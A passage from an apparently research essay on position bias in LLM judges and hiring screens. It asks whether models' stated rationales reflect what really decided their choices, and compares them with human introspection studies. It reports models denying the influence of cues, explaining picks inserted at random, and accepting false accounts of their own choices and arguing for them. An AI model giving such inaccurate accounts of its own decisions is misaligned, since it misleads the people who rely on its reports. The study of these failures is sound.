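The professor's opinion has the highest acknowledgement rate by the first method and the second lowest by the other. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) similarly distinguishes noticing a cue from using it, and treats keyword counts in judges' rationales only as supporting evidence. Marioriyad and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B noticed a cue but made little use of it. The model mentioned made-up labels about the writers' ethnicity in 46% of its reasons for factual answers, but swapping the labels moved its picks by only 3 points.

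A model that added a standard warning about order to every rationale would have an acknowledgement rate of 100%, but the warning wouldn't help anyone identify the picks that order had changed. A test could detect this by comparing how often rationales mention order when swapping the candidates changes the winner and when it doesn't.

### Asking the model directly

In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) had models make choices, such as which of two groups of people to save, after reading a cue that favoured one group. Some cues made the model less likely to choose the group they favoured. In a follow-up, the researchers asked the models whether anything in the prompt had tried to influence the decision and, if so, whether it had affected the choice.

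In 78% of trials with statistically significant backfires, the model identified the cue but denied it had any effect. The answers varied by model. GPT-5.2 gave this denial in 83% of its backfire trials on the task of choosing whom to save. DeepSeek had far fewer backfire trials, and in 92% of them it reported that the cue had affected it.

It's less clear how many of the denials were wrong. Suppose a cue that favours group A lowers A's share of the choices from 50% to 35%. Group B is then chosen 65 times in every 100 instead of 50, and as few as 15 of those 65 choices would have been different without the cue. In the other 50, a denial could be right that the cue didn't change the outcome, even though the cue made choosing B more likely every time.

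Blandfort and colleagues presented the options in both orders to balance out position effects, but didn't ask about order. They asked whether something "tried" to influence the model, which probably wouldn't bring order to mind. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes another approach, in which researchers plant reasoning that makes a model leave an item out of a list and then ask why the item is missing.

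Few studies, if any, seem to ask a model whether the order of two candidates affected its choice. A denial would be hard to interpret by itself, and people have also denied position effects on their own choices. It would be more useful to ask a question researchers can check, such as "Would you have picked Novak if his CV had come first?" They can compare the model's answer with its choices when the order is swapped, repeating the runs to allow for chance. Over the clerk's 100 pairs, a model that always said its pick would stay the same would be right about the 60 steady pairs and wrong about the 40 that flip. Its 60% score would look better than guessing, though it would have shown no knowledge of when order matters.

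## Evidence on how order becomes a pick and a pick becomes a list of merits

Asking a model why it chose a candidate reveals little about how the candidate's position affected the choice. Researchers can learn more by inspecting and editing the internal calculations of models whose weights are public, and by editing the conversation so that the model appears to have chosen the other candidate. These experiments examine how the order of the candidates affects the pick and how the pick affects the reasons the model gives.

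### Reading the second CV with the first in view

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and builds a representation of each token over many layers. In each layer, a token's representation draws on other tokens through a mechanism called attention. In most models, attention is causal, meaning a token can draw only on tokens before it.

If Reid's CV comes first, the model processes it without any information about Novak, then processes Novak's CV with Reid's available. Its representation of Novak's four years on the wards can therefore reflect Reid's twelve, but not vice versa. Swapping the CVs reverses this. Only text after both CVs, such as the model's answer, can draw on both. Models also encode each token's position, and the second CV is closer to the answer.

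*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces position bias to causal attention and position encoding. Its method applies attention between documents in both directions and replaces their order in the prompt with one calculated from the model's attention. The order in the prompt then has no effect, and the tested models also got better at several tasks, including judging. The paper explains how order can affect a verdict, but not why a model favours one position over the other.

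The model judges that Zhang and colleagues tested leaned towards the second slot, while most of Rozado's models favoured the first, so reading from left to right doesn't determine which slot a model favours. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues suspected that position bias came from either the training data or the left-to-right design. Both could contribute, since the design could make the slots unequal and training could determine which one a model favours.

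A fine-tuning experiment suggests that training affects how much order matters. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026), models chose between investment portfolios described by their expected return and risk. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on such choices and penalised it when its odds of picking a portfolio depended on the portfolio's position. The model then picked the first portfolio 49.9% of the time, compared with 57.3% for a version trained without those penalties, and it gave nearly equal odds to two copies of the same portfolio. Both versions read from left to right, so reading direction doesn't explain the difference between them, though other details of their training also differed.

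A model can favor early options without giving them more attention. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave models long lists of possible answers. With 80 options, Llama 3.1 8B spread its attention fairly evenly and Phi-4-mini put more on the later options, but both mostly picked early ones.

In another test, Lin and colleagues found the wrong answer that a model favoured most, then inserted the correct answer at different points in the list. The later the correct answer came, the less often the model chose it instead. That could explain primacy, because an early favourite is hard to replace. But their lists had at least five options, and many models favour the second of two candidates, so the explanation may not apply to pairs.

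### Switching off part of the bias

In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) edited the internal activity of 41 open models as they judged pairs of answers, to find which parts of a model carry position bias. They ranked the models' attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention, and switched off the highest-ranked ones. This reduced position bias by 33% to 54%, while switching off random heads reduced it by about 3%. Switching off heads chosen on one set of questions also reduced the bias by 51% on other questions.

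Because the researchers intervened, this is evidence that the heads help cause the bias. Roughly half or more of the bias remained, so other parts of the models must contribute to it too. Mukherjee and Sitaram estimate that 82% of the biased effect passes through later components before it reaches the output.

They also found that a judge's internal activity can contain better information than its verdict reflects. On LLMBar, a test in which the worse answer looks better, verdicts from 50 judges agreed with people only 45.6% of the time, even after averaging over both orders. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on a judge's internal activity, agreed with people 84.6% of the time. Much of this agreement came from surface features such as length. With these removed, agreement fell to 68.6%, still well above the 50.7% for a probe trained on shuffled labels.

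A model could therefore describe an answer's merits accurately even if those merits had little effect on its verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three claims: that a probe can find information in the model, that changing the model's internal activity changes its verdict, and that the model used the information to reach its verdict. Their experiments establish only the first two. A rationale that cites a merit as the reason for a verdict is an example of the third.

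### Predicting a flip from one order

In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), Shaik, Villuri and Doboli trained a probe to predict whether a judge's pick would change if the two answers swapped places. The probe used only the judge's internal activity from one order, recorded just before the verdict. The researchers ran the other order to check the prediction.

One study tested four small open models as judges on 534 pairs from JudgeBench, a collection of answers for testing LLM judges. Swapping the order of 100 of the pairs changed 19 to 47 verdicts, depending on the judge. Chance can't explain these flips, because repeating the same 100 pairs in the same order never changed a verdict.

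The table lists each probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen pair that flips higher than a randomly chosen pair that doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5. The baseline combines the judge's pick, its stated confidence, how strongly it leans towards one verdict, and the difference in length between the answers.

| Judge | Flip rate | Baseline | Probe | Same method on MT-Bench, without retraining |
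|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.4% | 0.578 | 0.640 | 0.685 |
| Qwen3-4B | 31.5% | 0.668 | 0.762 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.3% | 0.776 | 0.850 | 0.853 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.3% | 0.508 | 0.621 | 0.734 |

The baseline needs to include the judge's pick because a verdict that goes against the judge's usual lean is more likely to stay the same when the answers are swapped. A probe could therefore do well just by detecting which answer the judge was about to pick. To rule this out, Shaik and colleagues also compared pairs whose verdict flipped with pairs whose verdict held, using only pairs with the same pick. The probes still beat the baseline by 0.108 to 0.126.

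The internal activity thus contains information about a pick's sensitivity to order that the judge's stated confidence and the other baseline measures miss. This doesn't show that the model uses this information or could report it. The probe might, for example, be detecting how closely matched the answers are, which the baseline may capture only roughly.

The result also can't show whether the pick was already sensitive to order before the reasoning began. The judges wrote brief reasoning and a confidence score before the verdict, so the activity that the probe read could reflect that text. A better test would run the probe at the end of the second answer, before the judge writes anything.

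### Reasons written for a choice already made

When a model names a winner and then explains the choice, the explanation can't have caused the pick, because it was written afterward. It might still mention considerations that influenced the pick. But the winner's name is now part of the text the model is continuing, so the name can also shape the explanation.

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) used a guessing game with two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The prompt listed ten numbered options, told the model to choose one secretly and had it reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point and therefore the same internal state, so any secret choice would have been the same in every run. When Shkolnikov later asked which option the model had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten.

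He then selected an option by random sampling and added it to the conversation. The model's later answers matched that option about 99% of the time, and its explanations also fit that option. Because the selection was random, no quality of the option could explain why it won in that run rather than another.

As a control, Shkolnikov gave the models both a secret choice and a reason for it, such as that the option was even-numbered. When asked later, the models repeated that reason, whereas they supplied one of their own when the conversation contained none. The study doesn't report how often the explanations followed the choice, and its options were bare numbers, which have few merits to compare. Two real CVs give a model considerations it could have used, so an invented reason is harder to identify.

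A written choice can also make a model less likely to change its answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B about the latitudes of cities, then asked for a final answer after showing or withholding advice. In half of the conditions, they replaced the model's first answer with "xx". The model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible.

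When the model could see its first answer and received no advice, it never changed that answer. Its confidence in the answer also rose, although seeing it gave the model no new evidence about the city. If the same happens after a hiring verdict, writing Reid's name would make the model more confident in choosing her, and it might then describe her merits more confidently too.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether models would justify a choice they hadn't made. The test adapted experiments in which people often failed to notice that a researcher had switched their choice. Fifteen models each picked the better of two chatbot responses and explained why. Wu then congratulated each model on preferring the other response and asked what made that one stronger, with the original pick and explanation still in the conversation.

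Nine models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4.1% to 33.0%. In one case, DeepSeek-V3 first preferred response B for steering the discussion towards practical steps and called A unhelpful and repetitive. After Wu's false statement, it praised A as focused and clear and criticised B for introducing a confusing tangent. DeepSeek-V3 rarely did this, and it caught 99 of 100 such statements in a pilot.

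A model can catch the false statement by reading its earlier answer, without any insight into the original decision. When Wu had models first give only a letter, with no explanation, four of the 15 accepted significantly more false statements. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught nearly every false statement, and one accepted fewer without the explanation.

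Accepting a misstated pick also doesn't prove that a model had lost track of its real one. Wu's question asked for arguments in favour of the other response, and some models may have just supplied them. In a separate condition, Wu stated the model's pick correctly but disagreed with it and asked the model to reconsider. Among the 13 models tested properly, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time.

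So at least some models can argue for a candidate because the conversation records it as their pick. A swap test gives the model no false information, but the model still has to explain the pick it has just written, so its reasons might follow from the pick even if order decided it. These experiments show that this can happen, but not how often it does when a model compares two applicants.

### Reasoning before the verdict

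Asking a model for its reasons before its pick is an obvious remedy if reasons written afterwards tend to defend the pick, but the evidence for it is much less favourable than *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests. The guide recommends this approach, stating that a detailed rationale before the verdict reduces a judge's reliance on position.

Buchanan and Foster compared four small models with and without an instruction to explain their reasoning before choosing a portfolio. They estimated α, each model's average bias, in log-odds, towards the portfolio listed first. When two portfolios are evenly matched, the odds of picking the first are e^α, which gives the percentages below.

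| Model | First pick in an even pair, no reasoning | First pick in an even pair, with reasoning | Value of first slot, no reasoning | Value of first slot, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 93% | 4.5 | 14.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 59% | 82% | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67% | 89% | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 58% | 24% | 1.0 | −1.9 |

Reasoning also made most of the models respond more strongly to the portfolios themselves, so a larger α might only mean that their choices had become more decisive. The last two columns account for this. Dividing α by the strength of that response gives the value of the first slot in percentage points of expected return, before any penalty for risk. That value rose in three models. In Qwen3 8B it changed sign and nearly doubled in size.

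Buchanan and Foster suggest that the reasoning may rationalise the bias or introduce a new dependence on what the model has already written. Kumaran and colleagues' result makes the second possibility plausible. After reading the CVs in a particular order, the model may write a first sentence that favours Reid and then build on it. The first portfolio was also always labelled "A", so some of the effect could come from the label rather than the order.

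Other results are mixed. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared judges' assessments of the same pair in both orders. Removing the reasoning step always reduced the mean squared difference between the two assessments, even where it increased the mean absolute difference. Squaring gives large differences extra weight, so the benefit came from avoiding extreme cases of position bias. When judges ranked a whole list, however, comparing the answers in pairs first gave the least position bias. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy without greatly reducing the preference for early options.

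Models built to reason at length can still be sensitive to order. Claude Opus 5 was when it compared experimental designs, but the test didn't include a run without thinking, so we can't tell whether thinking helped. In the legal study, more reasoning reduced flips in one model and increased them in another.

Reasons that a model writes before picking can at least contribute to the pick. But the order of the candidates may already have influenced those reasons, much as applicants' names did in the experiment by Macar and colleagues.

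### Does order change the verdict or the weight of the merits?

As the audit of Novak's degree illustrated, order could give one slot a bonus separate from the merits, or it could change how much each merit counts, for instance because the model reads Novak's four years after Reid's twelve. In the second case, the rationale might accurately report how the model weighed the merits, though that weighing would depend on the order.

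The two possibilities can be written as formulas. Let q₁ and q₂ be the overall quality of the applicants in the first and second slots, with zero as average. The lean towards the first applicant, in log-odds, is then

- w(q₁ − q₂) + b if order adds a fixed bonus b
- w₁q₁ − w₂q₂ if order changes the weight of the applicants' merits.

When two applicants are equally good, the first formula gives a lean of b whether they are strong or weak. The second gives (w₁ − w₂)q, which depends on their shared score, q. If w₁ is 1.2 and w₂ is 0.8, two applicants who both score 2 produce a lean of 0.8 towards the first slot, and two who both score −2 produce a lean of 0.8 towards the second.

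Yin and colleagues found this pattern with strong and weak résumés, and a fixed bonus can't explain it. The portfolio experiment is also evidence against a fixed bonus for some models. Qwen3 8B leaned towards the first slot on one set of portfolios (α = 0.30) and towards the second on ten randomly drawn sets (average α = −0.99). But Llama 3.1 8B's lean hardly varied with the portfolios' risk and return, as we would expect from a fixed bonus.

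Unfortunately, a changing lean doesn't prove that order changes the weighing, because the second formula can be rewritten as

w₁q₁ − w₂q₂ = ½(w₁ + w₂)(q₁ − q₂) + ½(w₁ − w₂)(q₁ + q₂).

The first term on the right gives both applicants' merits the same weight. The second is a slot bonus that depends on the total quality of the pair. A model that weighs the applicants evenly and then favours the first slot when both are good would make the same picks as one that gives more weight to whatever it reads first. Deleting Novak's degree in each order can rule out a fixed bonus but can't tell these two models apart.

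The merits matter in either case. Across seven open models, Buchanan and Foster found that the order of the portfolios determined the choice in none of the 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk, 14% of those that required a trade-off between the two, and 42% of those between portfolios designed to be equally attractive.

The internal evidence doesn't settle the question either. The attention heads that Mukherjee and Sitaram switched off might carry a simple preference for a slot or affect how the model compares the answers' merits. They found that most of the biased effect passes through later components, but those could be passing on either kind of signal. Order can also change how long a model thinks even when the pick stays the same, which suggests it sometimes affects more than the final choice.

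To separate the effect of the pick from that of the order, a researcher could write the verdict for the model, once for Reid and once for Novak in each order, and ask for reasons. If the reasons depended only on who was named the winner, the hospital would learn little from them about how the candidates compare. If Reid was named the winner both times, but the model called Novak's four years limited when Reid came first and solid when Reid came second, order would be affecting how the model described the merits. This wouldn't show that the description affected a pick the model made for itself.

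A researcher could test this more directly by asking for the reasons before the verdict and switching off the attention heads that carry position bias while the model writes the reasons. If the pick changed from Reid to Novak but the reasoning still weighed their merits the same way, order would probably have acted on the verdict directly. If the reasoning changed too, the researcher could give the altered reasoning to the unedited model and see whether it was enough to change the pick.

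## People who chose by position, and whether their reasons were false

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes two studies in shops that found a similar pattern in people. The researchers told passers-by that they were conducting a consumer survey. They had been trying to influence people's opinions of clothes through smell, which didn't work, and they discovered the effect of position by accident.

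### Four identical pairs of stockings

In one study, 378 people judged four different nightgowns. In the other, 52 people judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Each person said which item was the best quality and then explained why. In both studies, people chose the right-most item much more than a quarter of the time. With the stockings, they chose it almost four times as often as the left-most.

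Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, give the full split for the stockings, taken from a 1978 paper by the same two psychologists. From left to right, the shares were 12%, 17%, 31% and 40%, or 6, 9, 16 and 21 of the 52 people. If position had no effect, a split at least this uneven would turn up only about once in 70 tries.

Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked whether it could have had an effect, nearly everyone said no, and most looked worried by the question. Nisbett and Wilson think people answer such questions by considering what would plausibly make someone like a pair of stockings, rather than by recalling how they chose. People would then cite knit, weave or sheerness rather than position on a table, which doesn't seem like a plausible reason.

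Nisbett and Bellows tested this idea in an experiment that the same paper reports. Participants read a long file about a woman applying for a job as a counsellor in a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts about her, such as whether she had an excellent academic record or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants rated her and then estimated how each fact had affected their ratings. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such facts would affect them.

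For ratings of the applicant's intelligence, the participants' estimates correlated 0.94 with the real effects, and the outsiders' guesses correlated 0.98. For ratings of how likeable, sympathetic and flexible she seemed, the participants' correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.14, and the outsiders' were similar. These correlations are imprecise because each is based on only five facts. Still, people can evidently be right about why they made a judgment without any special knowledge of how they made it. Nisbett and Wilson therefore count a correct explanation as evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

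Some shoppers who denied that position affected them may have been right. An even split would give each pair of stockings 13 of the 52 choices, and changing 11 choices would turn that into the observed split. Position may therefore have affected only about a fifth of the shoppers. But sheerness can't explain any shopper's preference, because all four pairs were equally sheer.

Nisbett and Wilson concede that some people may have denied the effect to avoid looking silly. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) raises a broader objection to *Telling More Than We Can Know*. It argues that the earlier paper's data don't hold up under an analysis of demand characteristics, the cues in an experiment that suggest what answer the researcher wants. The stocking study contains one such cue, since asking which pair is best implies that one of them is, much like a prompt that doesn't let a model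 declare a tie.

### An advantage for the last pair without a preference for the right

Position might have affected the result even if no shopper preferred the right-hand side. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, point out that shoppers may have looked at the stockings from left to right and moved on to the next pair whenever it was as good as the one before. Anyone who followed that rule strictly would have ended up with the right-most pair, but only 40% of shoppers chose it.

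A looser version of the rule fits better. Suppose a shopper keeps a current favourite, finds each new pair just as good, and in effect tosses a coin to decide whether to switch. The last pair has to win one toss. The third has to win one and survive another, and each of the first two needs three tosses to go its way. From left to right, the chances are

(½)³, (½)³, (½)², ½ = 12.5%, 12.5%, 25%, 50%.

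The observed 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% differ from these figures by less than chance would often produce with only 52 people. Such a shopper never considers position, so she could truthfully say that it played no part in her thinking. But she would be wrong to say that it didn't affect her choice, because moving a pair from the far left to the far right would quadruple its chance of being chosen.

### Later studies of which side people choose

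Nakajima and colleagues looked for the same preference in Japan. They estimated from photographs how many chopsticks people had taken from three bins in a campus cafeteria, and counted the gaps on supermarket shelves where identical products stood in several rows. They also describe an earlier mock-shop experiment in which people wore a blood-pressure cuff on one arm, which led them to use the other hand without realising that this was the cuff's purpose.

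| Choice | Share taken from each place, left to right |
|---|---|
| Stockings | 12%, 17%, 31%, 40% |
| Chopsticks | 24%, 31%, 46% |
| Supermarket products in two rows | 46%, 54% |
| Supermarket products in three rows | 30%, 34%, 36% |
| Supermarket products in four rows | 21%, 23%, 27%, 29% |
| Mock shop, right hand | 8%, 8%, 22%, 62% |
| Mock shop, left hand | 63%, 17%, 13%, 7% |

People chose the right-hand side more often in every setting except when they used their left hand. This exception suggests that the preference in some of these studies comes from which item is easiest to reach and has little to do with judging quality. The coin-toss rule isn't a good general explanation either, because it predicts an even split between two rows, and shoppers took 54% of the products from the right. Its predictions are close to the figures for chopsticks, but hardly anyone compares chopsticks for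 quality, so this is weak evidence that people follow the rule.

Other researchers have found different preferences or none. Nakajima and colleagues cite a study of supermarkets in southern California, where 52% of the products came from the middle of three rows. In another study, passers-by choosing athletic socks favoured the right only when they were short of time. Two studies of shelf layout, one in real shops and one in a simulation, found no effect of horizontal position.

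In *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation*, Kuehberger, Kogler and colleagues (2006) found that people preferred the right-most item only in one particular spatial arrangement. The stocking result is therefore a poor guide to which slot people favour in general, though it is still a useful example of the reasons people give when position has affected a choice. The experiments also showed that people could predict the preference correctly if they had enough to help them imagine the situation. This counts somewhat against Nisbett and Wilson's view that position seems too outlandish a cause for people to consider.

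### Explaining a choice that someone secretly switched

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) point out in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* that choosing between identical stockings is a strange task, and they used faces instead. Eighty people saw 15 pairs of photographs of women, for four seconds each, and chose the more attractive face in each pair. They had to explain six of their choices. In three of those six cases, the experimenter had used a card trick to replace the chosen photograph with the rejected one. Most people didn't notice, an effect the researchers call choice blindness.

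Participants detected 27.5% of the switches. After excluding these and some unusable recordings, the researchers had 228 explanations of real choices and 163 of switched ones. They compared the two sets on more than 30 measures, including hedging, pauses, laughter and complexity of language. Only two differences stood out, both in the longer explanations. Explanations of real choices contained more nouns (8.9% of words, versus 7.8% for switched choices) and more positive adjectives (4.7% versus 3.7%).

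Chance would probably produce a couple of differences that size among so many comparisons, and neither appeared in an earlier set of explanations from the same group. The methods could detect differences, since they found more than 20 between men's and women's explanations.

Some participants may have been describing the face they originally chose. But other reasons fitted only the face in front of them. For example, someone who had picked the dark-haired woman cited a love of blondes. A fluent and specific explanation is therefore poor evidence that its reasons led to the choice. The explanations of real choices may still be true, because a true explanation and an invented one can contain the same share of nouns. The researchers measured how people talked and had no independent record of why they had chosen each face.

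In a commentary, Moore and Haggard objected that the choice was trivial and that participants might have suspected a switch without admitting it. Johansson and colleagues replied that 84% of the people who had reported no switches in an earlier experiment were sure they would have noticed one. The researchers had also switched jams and teas at a supermarket tasting stall, where shoppers caught no more than a third of the switches.

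Swapping the order of two CVs differs from switching a photograph after someone has chosen it, because the model did pick the applicant it praises. The merits it cites could therefore have contributed to the choice, though its wording is weak evidence of whether they did.

### Whether the shoppers' introspection failed

*Telling Just What We Know* (*Philosophy*, 2025) argues that people have misread the stocking study. Introspection about a decision should tell us about the process of deciding, such as what a shopper thought as she compared the stockings, but critics of introspection fault her for missing what caused that process. The article calls this mistake the fallacy of equivocal targets. It also describes a fallacy of equivocal mechanisms, which is confusing introspection with reasoning about a decision or looking back on it.

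The coin-tossing shopper supports the article's point about targets. She could describe every comparison correctly without knowing that the last pair had an advantage, which she would have to work out from the probabilities. Nisbett and Wilson accept part of the point about mechanisms. They admit that their studies can't show that people could never report accurately on a decision. Showing that would require interrupting people as they chose. They also think the shoppers answered from general ideas about stockings. If so, their answers didn't test how well introspection works.

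A philosopher commenting on the article by Newell and Shanks adds that identical stockings are an unfair test of introspection, like testing colour vision in dim light. None of the shoppers had a good reason to prefer one pair, so they could not find one by introspection, and any reason they gave was bound to be wrong.

The best reply is that the interviewers asked the shoppers why they chose as they did, and a wrong answer is still wrong even if introspection isn't to blame. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, illustrates this with imaginary shoppers. One of them, Roberto, takes the right-most stockings because of their position and then says he chose them for being the brightest. He knows which pair he chose, but his explanation is ill-grounded, meaning he lacks evidence for it, and it leaves him believing that one of four identical pairs is brighter than the rest.

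Another of her shoppers, Swati, hears "why" as a request to justify her choice. A justification doesn't have to describe what caused the choice, but brightness can't justify the choice either, because the pairs are identical.

The reply matters more than the objection does to someone who has to rely on a rationale. The hospital director wants to know why Reid got the job. A description of the model's reasoning that left out what tipped the decision wouldn't tell her that, even if it was accurate.

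### What "Why this one and not the other?" requires

A rationale can leave out the order of the candidates and still be true. "Why did you pick Reid?" has many correct answers, including that she is well qualified. "Why Reid and not Novak?" has fewer, because a correct answer must give a difference between the two that affected the choice. Whether a rationale is a false answer to the second question depends on what it claims about the comparison and on how order affected the pick.

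Suppose that Reid and Novak both have twelve years' experience and the model rates them equally. The full explanation for choosing Reid is that they were equally good and she was listed first. It would be true to say that Reid has twelve years' experience, which may be why she beat other applicants, but false to say that it makes her stronger than Novak.

Bortolotti gives a similar example, in which a company director says she hired Tim over Arya partly because he had more relevant experience. Arya had just as much, as anyone could see by comparing their CVs.

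The error is harder to catch when different merits balance. If the model gives Reid's longer experience and Novak's degree equal weight, the applicants differ on both merits, but neither determines the choice. An explanation that her experience outweighed his degree is then wrong about how the model rated them, although it fits every fact in the CVs.

**Reversing a fragile preference.** Suppose that, in the made-up scores from earlier, Reid has 5 points and Novak has 5.1, and the candidate listed first gets a bonus of 0.2. When Reid comes first, she wins by 5.2 to 5.1 because the bonus outweighs Novak's slight lead on the merits. A rationale that calls Reid the stronger applicant reverses the model's own judgment of their merits.

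When Novak comes first, he wins by 5.3 to 5. A rationale that calls him the stronger applicant now matches the model's preference, and he would also have won if neither slot carried a bonus. It omits only that he would have lost from the second slot. The same flip can produce one rationale that is false about which applicant the model preferred and one that is true. Both may sound equally convincing, and it would take many runs in both orders to find out which one is true.

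If order changed how the model weighed the applicants' merits, then Reid's experience outweighed Novak's degree in this order but wouldn't have in the other. A rationale that leaves out the effect of order is true but incomplete.

Bortolotti describes a very similar case, in which a shopper named Sylvia chooses the right-most stockings because she believes they are the brightest, and gives that as her reason. Bortolotti counts her explanation as accurate and her belief as false, and notes that the belief might have changed if the stockings had been arranged differently. With applicants, it is harder to call the belief false, since whether four years' experience is enough is a matter of judgment.

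People can be fairly good at reporting how they weighed things. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, participants said how much each attribute of the options had mattered to them. The average correlation between their answers and the weights that best fitted their choices was 0.57 to 0.86, depending on the study. This is much better than the results for likeability and sympathy in the 1970s. But a person could report her weights perfectly without realising that seeing the options in another order would have changed them.

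One objection is that every explanation leaves out earlier causes. A manager can truthfully say she hired Novak for his degree without explaining how she came to value degrees. That seems right, so a rationale that correctly reports the model's weighing isn't false for omitting order. But the omission can still mislead. The manager can defend her respect for degrees, which applies whichever CV she reads first, whereas nobody would defend giving Reid the job because a clerk put her CV on top.

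### Where the comparison between shoppers and models breaks down

Shoppers and models can both choose partly by position and then praise what they chose. Both can also draw on explanations they already know, since a shopper knows what people usually want from stockings and a model has learned from human writing what employers want in a ward manager.

Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders would therefore make a good test for models. A researcher could give a second model both CVs and the winner's name, ask it to guess why that applicant won, and then delete each merit in turn to see how much it had mattered to the first model's choice. If the second model's guesses predicted the results as well as the first model's rationale did, the hospital would learn little from the rationale that an outsider couldn't have guessed.

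The main difference is that a researcher can rerun a model from the same starting point. If an interviewer rearranged the stockings and asked the same shopper again, she would remember her first answer and might stick to it. Nisbett and Wilson had only group totals, which show that position affected some choices but not which shoppers made them. Showing different people different orders would give a better estimate of the average effect, but people who favour the left would still cancel out people who favour the right. With a model, a researcher can measure the effect on one pair of applicants by running both orders repeatedly.

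The shoppers could also look back at the first pair of stockings after examining the last, whereas most models can't revise their representation of the first CV after reading the second. If a shopper denied the effect of position out of embarrassment, she was insincere rather than mistaken, and it is unclear whether anything comparable happens in a model.

Rerunning a model can also help separate a tie from a fragile preference, as it did in tests by Yin and colleagues. A shopper who chose the right-most of four different nightgowns might have liked them all equally or slightly preferred another, and a single choice can't show which.

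## Ways of correcting for order, and what they do to the reasons

A company that knows the order of the candidates affects its model's choice can correct for this in several ways. Most of them change how the company picks the winner but not the written reasons. A correction can therefore make the choice fairer without producing reasons that explain it.

### Judging both orders

The simplest correction is to run every comparison in both orders, name a winner only if the same candidate wins both times, and otherwise report a tie. On the clerk's 100 pairs, this would name a winner in 60 and report a tie in 40.

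The hospital then has two opposed rationales for each tie. Suppose the model picked Reid for her experience when her CV came first, and Novak for his degree when his did. If the system reports a tie but passes on only the first rationale, the director reads why Reid is the stronger applicant, even though the system has discarded that verdict.

If the system passes both texts on to her, she learns what the model found to praise in each applicant. But she could easily mistake them for a balanced comparison, when the model wrote each one to argue for a winner.

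The system could also drop both rationales and state that the model picked a different applicant in each order. This is the only accurate explanation of the tie, but it includes no information about Reid or Novak. The most informative report would put this statement first and attach both rationales.

Asking the model for a fresh explanation of the tie is risky, because it would probably write that experience and education balance out when they may not. With the made-up scores of 5 and 5.1, the model has a slight preference, but a first-slot bonus of 0.2 hides it and this rule produces a tie. Sampling many times at a higher temperature could reveal the preference.

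The rule also misses some order effects when verdicts vary by chance. In the earlier example, Reid wins 90% of runs when her CV comes first and 40% when it comes second, so one run in each order gives opposite verdicts 58% of the time. In the other 42% of cases, both runs pick the same candidate, and the hospital would miss a large order effect.

### Choosing the order at random

A fixed rule such as alphabetical order gives the same people the favoured slot at every employer that uses it. Tossing a coin for each pair prevents that. Before the toss, Reid's chance of winning is the average of 90% and 40%, or 65%, and over many applicants the advantage of the better slot evens out. This helps researchers compare groups of applicants without slot biasing the comparison.

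Once a coin toss has set the order, the candidate's chance of being chosen is 90% or 40%, depending on the order, just as it would be if the clerk had set the order by hand. The model receives the same prompt either way, so its rationale should be no different. If reversing the order would change the model's choice, the coin has in effect picked the winner, but the rationale attributes the choice to her experience.

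Choosing at random between two close finalists may be reasonable. But an employer that orders the CVs at random and asks the model for only one verdict doesn't know which of its decisions depended on that order.

### Letting the model abstain

In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman and colleagues let nine models abstain when two applicants were equally qualified. They had language models write résumés with exactly the qualifications required by 186 job descriptions, mostly for technology companies. They then added or removed one to three qualifications to create pairs with a known better-qualified applicant, much as Roy and colleagues did later. For the equal pairs, they reworded a résumé and gave the two versions names, awards or memberships that suggested applicants of different races or genders.

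The next table shows a follow-up with ten nurse practitioner jobs. A good judge would score close to 100% in the first two columns and close to zero in the last.

| Model | Abstained on equal pairs | Picked the stronger applicant on unequal pairs | Abstained on unequal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 59% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98% | 86% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94% | 93% | 5% |
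| DeepSeek 3.1 | 93% | 82% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 84% | 90% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 84% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 54% | 90% | 9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46% | 74% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23% | 78% | 12% |

Llama 3.3 70B abstained on nearly every equal pair, but it also abstained on 40% of the pairs in which one applicant was stronger, so its abstentions are less informative about the applicants than Claude Sonnet 4's. Some of the abstentions that count as errors are defensible. In one technical pair, seven of eight models abstained although one résumé listed a computer science degree and the other listed no education. The job asked for a degree "or equivalent practical experience", which the second applicant arguably had.

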